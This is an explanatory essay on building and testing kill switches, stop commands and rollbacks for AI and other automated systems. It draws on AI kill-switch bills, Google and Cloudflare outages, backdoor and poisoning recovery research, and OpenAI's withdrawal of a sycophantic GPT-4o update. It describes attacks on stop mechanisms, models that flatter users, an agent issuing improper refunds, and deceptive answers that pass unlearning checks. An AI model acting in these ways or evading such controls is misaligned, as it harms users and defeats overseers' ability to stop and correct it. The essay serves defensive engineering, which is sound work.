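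His point about speed is a good objection to the emergency orders, since three parts of government would have to confer during an attack. It is a weaker objection to requiring the company to build the switch, because the company could use it without waiting for an order. The worry about misuse is harder to answer. The proportionality rule and the appeals limit misuse, but a company would have to obey a mistaken order for days before anyone corrected it.

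TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ordered shutdowns could also interrupt the work of businesses that depend on a model. If the government stopped the model behind the fraud service's dispute agent, the service would need another model or enough staff to handle disputes by hand. Requiring the backup option, instead of only considering it, would reduce this risk.

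### The Senate's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies to decide what a kill switch turns off. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, warning that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions.

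Paul's example is a fair criticism of a broad duty to turn things off, but it is less persuasive against scoped switches. If a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations starts giving wrong advice, a hospital needs a way to stop it. It also needs a fallback, such as a pharmacist's check, so doctors can keep prescribing safely.

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Kennedy said he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything. The objection blocked only the fast route, so the Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary process.

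### Knowing which agent to stop

The third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns organisations that use agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House in early September. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

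Several security companies advertise kill switches for agents. These typically revoke an agent's login or block its connections, and the vendors claim that customers can cut off a misbehaving agent at once. A vendor can easily demonstrate this on an agent it has chosen beforehand, but in a real incident someone first has to work out which agent is responsible.

Gottheimer's office says most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems. It gives no figures, and the bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and could profit from the standards. Still, the difficulty is real, because employees can start agents themselves and other agents come inside software the organisation has bought.

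Suppose 12 of the fraud service's 40 agents share one login, and payment records show that an agent using this login issued 300 improper refunds. If the operators revoke the login, they stop the faulty agent and also 11 others that may be working properly. If each agent had its own login, the operators could stop only the faulty agent.

An agent that an analyst has set up on her own computer is harder to find, because it uses her login and its actions look like hers. The service could require a separate login for any program that issues refunds and reject refund requests made without one. The analyst's agent would then be unable to issue refunds, even if no one had found it.

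## Delivering the stop command and testing it

At 14:45 the fraud service's operators decide to withdraw the 14:00 rule file. Until the payment servers stop using it, they keep turning away about 67 honest customers a minute. Suppose there are 4,000 servers in several countries. The stop command has to reach all of them, and none should obey a stop command from anyone but the operators.

### Who may order a stop

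Requiring as many signatures for a stop as for a new model might delay the stop by an hour at 3 a.m. A mistaken stop with a narrow scope does little damage. For example, returning to the previous rule file costs about €1,200 an hour in missed fraud, so the service can let one analyst on duty order it alone. Shutting down everything costs at least €48,000 an hour and should need a second person's approval. Lifting a stop should also need a second person's approval, because an intruder who has planted a bad file will want it back in use.

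Stop commands and updates should have different signing keys. Otherwise, a thief who used the analysts' key to issue a malicious rule file could use the same key to cancel the file's withdrawal. Staff may need a stop key at any hour, so they can't lock it in a safe as they would a root key. Each person on duty could carry one on a small hardware device.

### Automatic triggers

A program can hold a stop key as well. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues at Google argue for automatic action when a clear signal shows a particular failure, and say it is sometimes better to look for the cause afterwards. The fraud service correctly declines about four payments a minute, and the 14:00 rule file adds 67 wrongful declines a minute. A program that rejects the newest rule file whenever declines pass 40 in a minute would have acted by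 14:01 and spared about 2,900 customers.

Thieves can set off such a trigger deliberately. If a new rule blocks their stolen cards, they can try 50 of them in one minute, and the program will withdraw the rule. A trigger that checks every minute and errs once in 10,000 checks will also cause about 53 stops a year by accident. The service should therefore let the program go back only one rule file, at most once an hour, and have it call a person immediately.

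A trigger can also fail to go off. On 20 October 2026 a cable fault cut the power to one of Google's data centres in Britain. Batteries could carry the load for about five minutes, during which a controller was supposed to start the diesel generators. Google Cloud (2026) explains that engineers had disconnected the second of two power feeds for repairs, but the controller measured that feed's voltage on the supply side of the open switch. It detected a healthy supply and never started the generators. The backup controller ran the same logic, so it didn't start them either. When staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, the controller blocked them. The disruption lasted just over six hours.

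A trigger for the fraud service should likewise measure the result that matters. A count of declined payments would have shown the fault within a minute, whereas a check that the rule file had arrived and loaded would have passed at 14:00.

### What the command contains

The service can publish a numbered list of everything currently stopped and sign the whole list. A server that missed a stop then receives it with the next list, and a new server fetches the list before it screens its first payment. The entry for the bad rule file might look like this.

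| Field | Content | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| List number | 42 | An attacker resends list 41, which doesn't include this stop |
| Scope | Rule files, on all payment servers | A server stops more than the operators intended, or less |
| Target | The digest of the 14:00 file | An attacker uses the stop against a later, good file |
| Action | Reject this file and use the 13:00 file | Servers choose different fallbacks |
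| End | When a higher-numbered list leaves it out | A server resumes before anyone has fixed the fault |

The signature has to cover every field, or an intruder could widen the scope of a genuine stop command. The command also has to include the rule file's digest. Without it, anyone who had recorded a command such as "drop the newest rule file" could send it again a week later and remove a good file.

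Servers refuse a list with a lower number than the last one they accepted. Someone with a stolen stop key could therefore send a list with a very high number, so that servers refuse the genuine lists that follow. This is called a fast-forward attack. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, suggests a remedy for counters of this kind, which is to use a 64-bit number that may rise by at most one a second. A payment server that accepted its last list an hour ago would then refuse a jump of more than 3,600. Even if the counter rose every second, it would take more than 500 billion years to run out.

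### Forged and needless stops

A forged stop can do far more damage than the fault a real stop is meant to end. For example, a forged order to decline every payment would cost about €490,000 an hour, more than 24 times the damage from the bad rule.

Joyner and colleagues describe the same danger in lists of revoked login credentials, where one malicious list could lock out every machine a company owns. As a safeguard, each machine checks a new list and refuses it if the list revokes that machine's own credentials. Every machine would ignore a list that revoked them all, so the attacker does best by revoking half, which leaves the other half working. Further malicious lists can spread the damage, but engineers have more time to respond.

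A payment server could reject any ordinary stop command that would leave it unable to respond to payment requests or receive the next list. This check would also block a genuine full shutdown, so a full shutdown needs its own command format and two signatures.

A stop can also happen without anyone ordering it. On 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the service that filters unsafe content for all of Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud, customers' requests failed at a higher rate for nearly two hours, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. A system that has to check a kill switch before every payment depends on that switch in the same way.

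### Reaching every server and confirming the stop

Joyner and colleagues prefer to have each machine keep a copy of the latest revocation list and rely on it until a newer one arrives. If payment servers instead had to check a central service for stop commands before every payment, payments would halt whenever that service failed. Engineers could let the servers carry on without an answer, but Joyner and colleagues warn that an attacker could then overload the service to bring revoked credentials back into use.

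They also advise sending emergency changes through the ordinary update system with its speed limits raised, because people rarely use a separate emergency system and it may fail when needed. But the ordinary system may also be broken. In February 2017 a fault logged 350 million users out of Google's services. Walcer and colleagues recall that Google's teams had expected to manage the incident over the company's chat and video programs.

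The fraud service therefore needs a second route to its servers, with a separate network connection and separate logins, and staff should use it regularly. Because the servers check the signature on the list, either route can deliver it safely. The logins have to outlast any likely outage, which is why Joyner and colleagues call short-lived credentials a "time bomb", but longer-lived ones are more useful to a thief.

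A server should confirm which rules it is running, because receiving the list doesn't prove that it has applied the rules in it. Google's machines compute a digest of every file on their disks, and a central service compares the results with what should be there. But a program may read its settings only at start-up and keep using the old ones, so Google's system also runs a command that refreshes the program, restarting it if necessary.

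Each payment server could report the number of the list it has applied and the digest of the rule file in its memory. If 3,990 servers have reported by 14:46, the operators should assume that the other ten still use the bad file and direct payments away from them. They can also search later decision records for the rejected digest, which would show that a server hasn't stopped using the file.

### Permission to adapt that lapses

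A stop command can't reach a machine that has lost its connection. Operators can deal with this by giving each machine permission to adapt for only a short time, so that it stops adapting unless somebody renews the permission.

Suppose 20 machines each adjust the thresholds for 250 merchants. A permission lasts ten minutes, and each machine asks for a new one every three minutes.

1. The machine starts a timer and sends the renewal service a fresh random number.
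2. The service checks that nobody has stopped this machine. It signs a permission that contains the random number, the machine's name and the channel.
3. The machine checks the permission and may adapt until the timer reaches ten minutes.
4. If no newer permission has arrived by then, it holds the thresholds still. The payment servers continue to use them.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old permission. The machine starts the timer before it sends the request, so a delayed reply can't extend the ten minutes. Because it uses a timer, the machine doesn't need to know the time of day.

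If a machine renews at 14:00 and loses its connection at 14:02, it stops adapting at 14:10. A machine that has been renewing on schedule stops adapting seven to ten minutes after losing contact. An attacker who blocks its messages can't keep it learning longer than that.

If the renewal service crashes at 14:02, all 20 machines will have stopped adapting by 14:12, and all 5,000 thresholds will be frozen. This is tolerable for a while because each threshold can move by at most 0.02 a day, so after a full day none will have missed more than that in either direction. A permission that covered payment screening would be far more dangerous, since the same crash would stop the business.

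| Event | Switch that needs a stop message | Ten-minute permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operators order a stop | Learning stops within seconds | Learning may continue for up to ten minutes |
| One machine loses contact | It keeps learning until the connection returns | It stops within ten minutes |
| The central service fails | Every machine keeps learning and nobody can stop it | Every machine stops within ten minutes |
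| A thief steals the central key | He can stop learning | He can keep learning going |

The fraud service can use both, with the stop list for speed and the permission for machines that the list can't reach. The permission's lifetime is a compromise between tolerating outages and quickly stopping machines that have lost contact. If L is the lifetime and r is the time between renewals, the renewal service can be down for L − r before any machine freezes, which is seven minutes here. A one-day permission would survive most outages, but a machine that had lost contact could keep learning from poisoned data for a day.

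### Google Cloud's red button

In Google's outage of 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed new, untested code in every region. The code had a "red button", a switch to turn off that part of the policy check. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report, which gives the timings.

| Time since the outage began | Event |
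|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers start investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and start preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to send out |
| Within 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and the smaller ones begin to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google publishes its first notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last region, us-central1 in Iowa, recovers |

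Preparing and delivering the red button took about 30 of the first 40 minutes. Google doesn't explain why a switch built in May needed 15 more minutes of preparation in June. If engineers could have sent it immediately and it had spread as fast as the faulty policy, the crashes could have ended about half an hour earlier.

In its report, Google also blames the lack of a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time. Congdon (2025) suspects that the team relied on the red button instead of a flag, and concludes that kill switches are necessary but don't replace introducing new code gradually. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. Lorin Hochstein asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) how Google can know this, since the fault had stayed hidden for two weeks in live use. His doubt is reasonable,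 because a flag would have helped only if somebody had also tested a policy with blank fields.

The red button worked, but during recovery in us-central1, the restarting programs all tried to read the same policy database and overloaded it. Engineers had to limit how many could start at once and send some traffic to other databases. In an earlier, shorter notice, Google (2025) puts the main outage at three hours. The last product to recover, a service that runs AI models for customers, took about seven and a half hours, according to the updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

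Google's programs lacked randomised exponential backoff, which spreads repeated attempts over time. After n failed attempts, a program waits for

wait = a random time between 0 and b × 2^n seconds

where b is a starting value. Suppose the fraud service's 4,000 servers all restart and need the rule file from a database that can answer 100 requests a second. If they all ask at once, most requests fail, and if they all try again a second later, the overload continues. With b set to 1, servers that have failed six times spread their next attempts over 64 seconds. That is about 63 requests a second, which the database can handle.

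The service should lift a stop in the same gradual way, readmitting one group of servers at a time. After the British power failure, Google's data halls had electricity by 8:20 a.m., but engineers verified the storage before they began readmitting traffic in steps at 11:45.

The June outage is also a reason to have an independent route for stops and alerts. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, which delayed the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

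### Cloudflare's untried kill switch

Cloudflare's kill switch was much faster, and on 5 December 2025 it caused an outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, by gradually increasing how much of each web request the firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so the engineers turned it off with the kill switch, and the command reached every server within seconds.

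The test rules ran through a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later step in the program tried to use the rule's result and failed because there was none. The error had been in the code for many years.

The failure affected customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and its standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP (web) traffic, and almost every request to their sites returned an error. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had spread everywhere by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. The reversal began at 09:11 and was complete at 09:12, 25 minutes after the outage started. Cloudflare says its engineers identified the problem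 soon after the change, but doesn't explain why the reversal began only at 09:11.

Testing the switch on an "execute" rule in the older software would have prevented this outage. Stricter discipline would not have helped, because the staff had followed the standard procedure. If the fraud service has five rule actions, two software versions and three kinds of stop, a program can test all 30 combinations before each release. Each test should also send payments through the server after the stop, because Cloudflare's software failed only after the switch had disabled the rule.

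Hochstein has long conjectured that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve an attempt to fix a minor problem, or unexpected behaviour by a part meant to improve reliability. Cloudflare's 5 December outage fits both descriptions. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), he still calls himself "a huge fan of killswitches", because operators need ways to change a running system when it does something unforeseen.

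### How fast to send a stop

A staged rollout would have limited Cloudflare's outage, but staging every stop would prolong the harm from bad updates. The operators can compare the two costs. Suppose they send the stop for the 14:00 rule file to 1% of servers for a minute, then to 10% for another minute, and then to the rest. In the meantime the bad rule continues on the other servers and costs

(0.99 + 0.90) × €20,000 ÷ 60 = €630

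If sending the stop everywhere at once crashes the servers, merchants might have to approve payments unscreened. That would cost €48,000 an hour instead of €20,000, or about €11,700 extra over 25 minutes. Sending the stop in stages is cheaper if the chance of such a crash is above about 5%. The chance should be well below 5% for a stop that has passed its tests, so it can go everywhere at once, while an untried type of stop should go out in stages.

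Whether to stage a shutdown also depends on the harm the system is doing. If the dispute agent were stealing card data at a cost of €10 million an hour, the same two-minute delay would cost €315,000, so the operators should stop it everywhere immediately. Cloudflare's test tool was harming nobody, so staging its shutdown would have done almost no harm. Walcer and colleagues recommend matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the outage.

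One delivery system can handle both speeds. Joyner and colleagues recommend building it to work as fast as anyone might need, then setting limits that staff can raise in an emergency. The fraud service could stage every stop by default and require anyone who skips the stages to name the harm that waiting would cause. Each stage must last long enough for the monitoring to detect a failure, which took about three minutes at Cloudflare.

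### Drills

Software tests don't show whether people can use the switch. In 2016, during a 15-minute outage at YouTube, engineers tried a risky load-shedding procedure, which caused further failures instead of ending the outage. Walcer and colleagues advise staff to practise such measures beforehand. Joyner and colleagues suggest setting a maximum time between exercises for each person on duty, because even working emergency tools can be useless if the people using them are confused.

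Drills also need to cover unusual conditions. The data centre in Britain had tested its generators under load six days before the power failure. That test revealed faults, and the power feed was disconnected so engineers could repair them. The controller's error mattered only in that temporary arrangement. Google has since run tests that cut the incoming power and transfer the full load, and staff at the site now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

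The fraud service could add a harmless rule to its live rule file every month and, without warning, ask the analyst on duty to stop it. The engineers would record how long 99% of the servers took to confirm the stop. In some months they could use only the second delivery route, or disconnect a learning machine and check that its permission lapses on time. The exercise should continue until the analyst has lifted the stop and every server is working normally, since the longest delay in us-central1 came after the red button had worked.

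## Restoring earlier behaviour

Suppose the July fraud model goes live and, a week later, the operators want April's model back. They still have April's files, and the signature is still valid, but the payment servers reject anything older than what they have already accepted, because a rollback attack would use the same files. The signed stop list can send servers back to an earlier file in an emergency. For a lasting return, the operators need a way to publish the old model that the servers will accept as new.

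### Old content under a new number

The Update Framework numbers the versions of its signed lists, not of the files named in them, so the operators can restore April's model by signing a newer list that names it.

1. They look up the digest of April's model and check that their stored copy matches it.
2. They write a new targets file that lists this digest, raise the version number from 15 to 16 and set a new expiry date.
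3. Enough holders of the targets keys sign the new file.
4. The release system lists targets version 16 in a new snapshot file, raises the snapshot's own number and signs it.
5. It puts the new snapshot's number and digest into a new timestamp file and signs that too.
6. Each server finds that every number has gone up, accepts the lists and loads April's model.

| | April release | July release | Restoration |
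|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the targets file | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Digest listed for the model | a3f1… | 7c09… | a3f1… |

An attacker who resends version 14 still fails, and only people with the targets keys can create version 16. The check against old versions now also protects the restoration, because a server that has accepted version 16 will refuse July's list. April's files are identical to the ones the review panel tested, so the panel's results still apply. Any weaknesses that July's model corrected will also return.

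An option in the framework, meant for repositories that change often, stores each file under a name containing its digest. The repository can then keep both April's and July's models, so nobody has to upload April's again. The format also allows extra information about each file, so the operators could record that this is a restoration and why they made it.

Gathering three signers at night may take hours, so the operators could sign the restoration in advance. On the day they release version 15, they would also sign a version 16 that restores April's model, and lock it away. If July's model works well, the next release takes number 17, which makes any stolen copy of version 16 too old to use.

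### Hardware counters and emergency exceptions

Some devices keep the lowest acceptable version number in hardware, where software can't easily change it. Android's documentation describes the attack this prevents. An intruder whose access would normally end when the phone restarts installs an older version of the system, restarts into it, and uses one of its known flaws to gain permanent control.

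In Android Verified Boot, each signed system image has a number called a rollback index, which the maker raises as it fixes security flaws. The device starts an image only if

index in the image ≥ index stored on the device

A device can store several indexes for separately signed parts, and every one has to pass. Many devices also have room for two copies of the system, so one can serve as a spare. In the documentation's example, copy A has the indexes 42 and 101, and copy B has 43 and 103. While the device stores 42 and 101, it can start either copy. Once it raises the stored indexes to 43 and 103, it refuses copy A, which can no longer serve as a spare. The maker can wait until copy B has run well for a while before letting the device raise the indexes, but an attacker can also go back to copy A during that time.

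After that, the maker has to sign the old system again with an index of at least 43. The re-signed image can't help a device that can no longer start or connect to receive it. It also brings the old security flaw back on every device that installs it, even though an index of 43 or higher should mean that the flaw has been fixed. Combining the old behaviour with the new security fix is safer. This is easier if the model has its own index, because the operators can then restore the model without changing the program that runs it.

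Engineers may want an emergency exception, such as a maintenance command that makes a device accept a lower number. Anyone who can issue that command can carry out a rollback attack, so the command needs stricter approval than an ordinary release. The Update Framework is a good model because its clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files only after a change of keys that the root role has signed. The fraud service could likewise require three of its five root signers to sign each exception, which would name one device and one digest and expire after a day. The device can run its fallback until they have signed.

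### What has to go back together

If the operators restore only the model's weights, other parts of the service will still reflect July's version.

| Part | What happens if it stays as it was |
|---|---|
| Rules | If July's model took over gift-card fraud from the rule file, nothing looks for gift-card fraud any more |
| Preprocessing | April's weights receive numbers on July's scale |
| Optimiser state | Further training continues in the old direction |
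| Caches | Servers reuse scores that July's model calculated |
| Memories | The dispute agent follows notes based on July's mistakes |

Restoring everything in April's signed manifest keeps the weights and the preprocessing file together. The manifest doesn't cover the other parts in the table, so the operators have to deal with those separately.

The optimiser is the part of a training program that decides how far to move each weight, and many optimisers take past movements into account. A common rule is

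change = 0.9 × previous change + effect of new data

Suppose poisoned data has been lowering the weight on the amount by 0.01 per round. After the poisoning stops, the operators restore the weight to 0.5 but keep the optimiser's state. Even if the new data has no effect, the weight falls by 0.009 in the next round, then by 0.0081, and so on, for a total of 0.09, which leaves it near 0.41. The operators should restore the optimiser's state from the same checkpoint as the weights, or reset it.

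Some data should stay current when earlier behaviour is restored. Restoring a full backup from last week would also bring back last week's list of stolen cards and erase the record of keys the service has revoked since. It could reset the counters that stop a signer from using a one-time secret twice. The tamper-evident log should also keep its later entries and add one for the restoration.

### How many checkpoints to keep

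The merchants' thresholds have no releases to go back to, so the service has to save checkpoints. Suppose it saves one every 6 hours, and the operators discover a fault 50 hours after it began. In the worst case, the fault began just before a checkpoint was due, when the newest clean copy was almost 6 hours old. That copy is nearly 56 hours old when the operators need it.

The service has saved nine checkpoints since the fault began, and all of them contain it. It therefore has to keep at least ten. If it kept only nine, it would have deleted the clean copy about two hours before anyone noticed the fault. With T for the time between checkpoints and D for the delay before discovery,

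checkpoints to keep = D ÷ T, rounded up, + 1

| Checkpoint every | Age of the newest clean copy, at worst | Checkpoints to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Nearly 51 hours | 51 |
| 6 hours | Nearly 56 hours | 10 |
| 24 hours | Nearly 74 hours | 4 |

Saving checkpoints six times as often makes the clean copy only five hours newer. Finding the fault in 10 hours instead of 50 would make it 40 hours newer, so spending on monitoring usually helps more than spending on storage.

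Ten copies of a 50-megabyte fraud model take up half a gigabyte, while ten of a 131-gigabyte language model take up 1.3 terabytes, not counting optimiser state. Poisoning can go unnoticed for months, so the service also needs much older copies. It could keep every checkpoint for three days, one a day for a month and one a month for a year. That comes to 54 copies, compared with 1,460 if it kept them all for a year.

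If the operators don't know when the fault began, they can test a checkpoint from the middle of the series, discard the half that can't contain the newest clean copy, and repeat. With ten checkpoints, this takes at most four tests. The search works only if the test can detect the fault, and a test that doesn't include a backdoor's trigger won't detect the backdoor.

### Four ways to recover

Restoring a checkpoint discards 56 hours of honest fraud reports along with the bad data. Other methods are designed to keep what the system learned correctly.

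| Method | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | A clean copy | Loses everything learned since |
| Replay the learning without the bad data | A clean copy, the stored data and a list of what is bad | Takes time, and repeats any poison missing from the list |
| Estimate the bad data's influence and subtract it | Records of the updates it caused | Leaves an error of unknown size |
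| Retrain from the beginning | All the data and a list of what is bad | Costs most, and also repeats any poison missing from the list |

Subtracting a bad update can give the wrong result because later learning has already reacted to the bad data. Suppose a merchant's threshold starts at 0.80 and moves each day halfway towards the value that day's reports suggest. On Monday, false reports suggest 0.84, so the threshold rises to 0.82. On Tuesday, honest reports suggest 0.80, so it falls to 0.81. Subtracting Monday's rise of 0.02 gives 0.79, but replaying Tuesday without Monday gives the correct value of 0.80. The subtraction goes too far because Tuesday's reports had already undone half of Monday's rise.

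Replaying a few days of reports for 5,000 thresholds takes little computing, so the fraud service has no reason to estimate the result. A full replay for a large model can take a lot of computing. The service can reduce this by training several smaller models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. If all the bad data went into one of ten such models, the service has to retrain only that one. If criminals sent false reports through many merchants, the bad data probably reached all ten, and the service would have to retrain them all.

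### Measured recovery in federated learning

In federated learning, the operator can't replay the training without the clients, because the data is on their devices. Blocking a malicious client isn't enough to restore the model's earlier behaviour either. *FedTrident* (2026), a study of models that classify road conditions, notes that the client's earlier updates are still part of the shared model, and that they influenced the honest clients' later training.

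*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proposed replaying the training mostly on the server. The server stores the shared model and every client's update from every round. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it starts a fresh model and repeats the rounds, estimating the update each honest client would have sent. Errors in these estimates build up, so the server requests real updates from the clients in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large. In a test with 40 malicious clients, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. Full retraining achieved the same reduction, but *FedRecover* required 88% less work from the honest clients.

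If 1,000 merchants each send a 50-megabyte update in each of 200 rounds, the fraud service has to store 10 terabytes of history. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedUP* that someone who steals the stored updates may also be able to reconstruct private data from them. If the service uses secure aggregation, it never sees individual updates, so it can't store them.

More recent methods need less history. Romandini and colleagues use only the models from the last round. They find the large weights on which malicious and honest clients differ most, set them to zero in selected layers, and repair the model with a few more rounds of training. In their tests, accuracy on the malicious data fell to the level of a retrained model. The method assumes that most clients are honest and that the server has correctly identified the malicious ones.

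*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FAUN, which keeps the malicious clients' last ten updates and averages them. FAUN then uses a small clean dataset to find a change close to this average that would do even more harm. It subtracts that change from the model over ten rounds while the honest clients continue training. The honest clients then train alone for another 40 rounds. Zhao and colleagues compared FAUN with three other recovery methods, FedRecover, FedEraser and Crab, and with full retraining. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, and six of the 20 clients had planted a backdoor that worked on 99.8% of marked images.

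| Method | Time in seconds | Backdoor still works | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 124 | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| Crab | 338 | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| Retraining | 406 | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| FedEraser | 490 | 1.1% | 91.8% |
| FedRecover | 744 | 0.5% | 90.4% |

Two of the methods meant to avoid retraining took longer than retraining and gave a less accurate model. This is consistent with the 88% reported by Cao and colleagues, which refers to the clients' work, not the total time. FAUN was faster than retraining only because it ran 50 rounds instead of 200. Each of its rounds took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.0 for retraining. It can run fewer rounds because it starts from the poisoned model instead of an untrained one.

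On harder tasks, FAUN left slightly more of the backdoor behind than retraining did. The backdoor still worked on 1.3% of marked photographs after FAUN, compared with 0.2% after retraining, and on 2.7% of marked news items, compared with 0.7%. The experiments were small, and FAUN's inventors ran the other methods with their default settings. The results show that fast recovery is possible, but a bank would need tests on models of realistic size before relying on it.

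Estimated recovery also needs a check before the result is deployed. The recovery scheme in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) flags any estimated update that exceeds a set limit, then asks clients for exact updates in the final rounds. Romandini and colleagues warn that malicious clients could trigger automatic recovery repeatedly, so that the model never settles, and they limit how often it can run.

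### Unlearning poisoned data

When one organisation holds all the data, it can try machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget. No method removed the effects of every type of poisoning, and the researchers concluded that unlearning offers "limited benefit over retraining".

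*MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning, also found that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled examples to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", poisoning is a particularly good test. A backdoor that still works shows that the poisoned data still influences the model. Checking whether a model repeats a deleted text is less reliable, because the model can learn to stop repeating the text without losing what it learned from it.

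Retraining is more reliable, but only if the operators have found nearly all the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set and then retrained without 80% of the manipulated examples, but the harm remained. In a set of a million payments, the same proportions would leave 2,000 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their experiments with only a few hundred poisoned documents.

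Unlearning can do better than retraining when only some of the poisoned examples have been identified. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the identified examples, removed one kind of backdoor when researchers had found only 10% of the poison. A model retrained without those examples would have learned the backdoor again from the other 90%. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Operators with an incomplete list could therefore try both approaches and test each resulting model with the backdoor's trigger, if they know it.

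### Proving that the influence is gone

A merchant whose data has been removed, or a regulator, may want evidence of the removal. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes tests of a model's behaviour from tests of its internal parameters. Behavioural tests are easier because they need only the model's answers, but the company controls those answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that deceptive answers passed such tests about 97% of the time, although the model's internal representations had not changed. They propose comparing those representations instead. This requires the examiner to run both the old and new models with access to their inner workings, which an outside customer rarely gets.

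Operators can prepare a test of unlearning before they train the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues add faint random noise to some training examples and record it. After unlearning, they measure whether the model still responds more strongly to that noise than to fresh noise. If it does, those examples still influence the model. The test takes only one training run, but it can't check examples that nobody marked beforehand.

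*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) criticizes existing verification schemes for either needing extra records, such as logs and signed digests, or being easy to fool. For the fraud service, the extra records are worth keeping. If an outsider received a checkpoint's digest before the attack began, that checkpoint can't contain the attack. If the training platform is trustworthy, a provenance attestation can show that the bad batch wasn't among a retrained model's inputs. An estimate-and-subtract method leaves no comparable evidence, which is a good reason to prefer restoration or retraining when an outsider has to be convinced.

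### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was trying to improve the model's default personality but had focused too much on short-term feedback.

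Before release, results on stored test questions were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Testing with more users would still have had trouble revealing this fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

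| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes from early use, user feedback and internal signals that the behaviour is wrong, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | It begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The change to the system prompt was quick to make and reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback. OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Cloudflare restored an earlier feature file worldwide within minutes, but replacing a large model across a service with 500 million weekly users is a much bigger job. Most of the delay came earlier, in the two days between the end of the rollout and the first correction.

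OpenAI's accounts describe restoring the earlier model but don't mention any change to the memories ChatGPT had saved about users while the newer one was in use. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the earlier model also couldn't change what people had already done on the newer model's advice.

### Effects that remain

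By 14:45, the fraud service had turned away 3,000 honest customers because of the bad rule file. Restoring the 13:00 file did not complete their purchases. Likewise, if the dispute agent pays 300 improper refunds or e-mails a customer's details to a stranger, restoring its memory doesn't recover the money or unsend the e-mail. The service can ask for the money back and apologise, but those are new actions that may fail.

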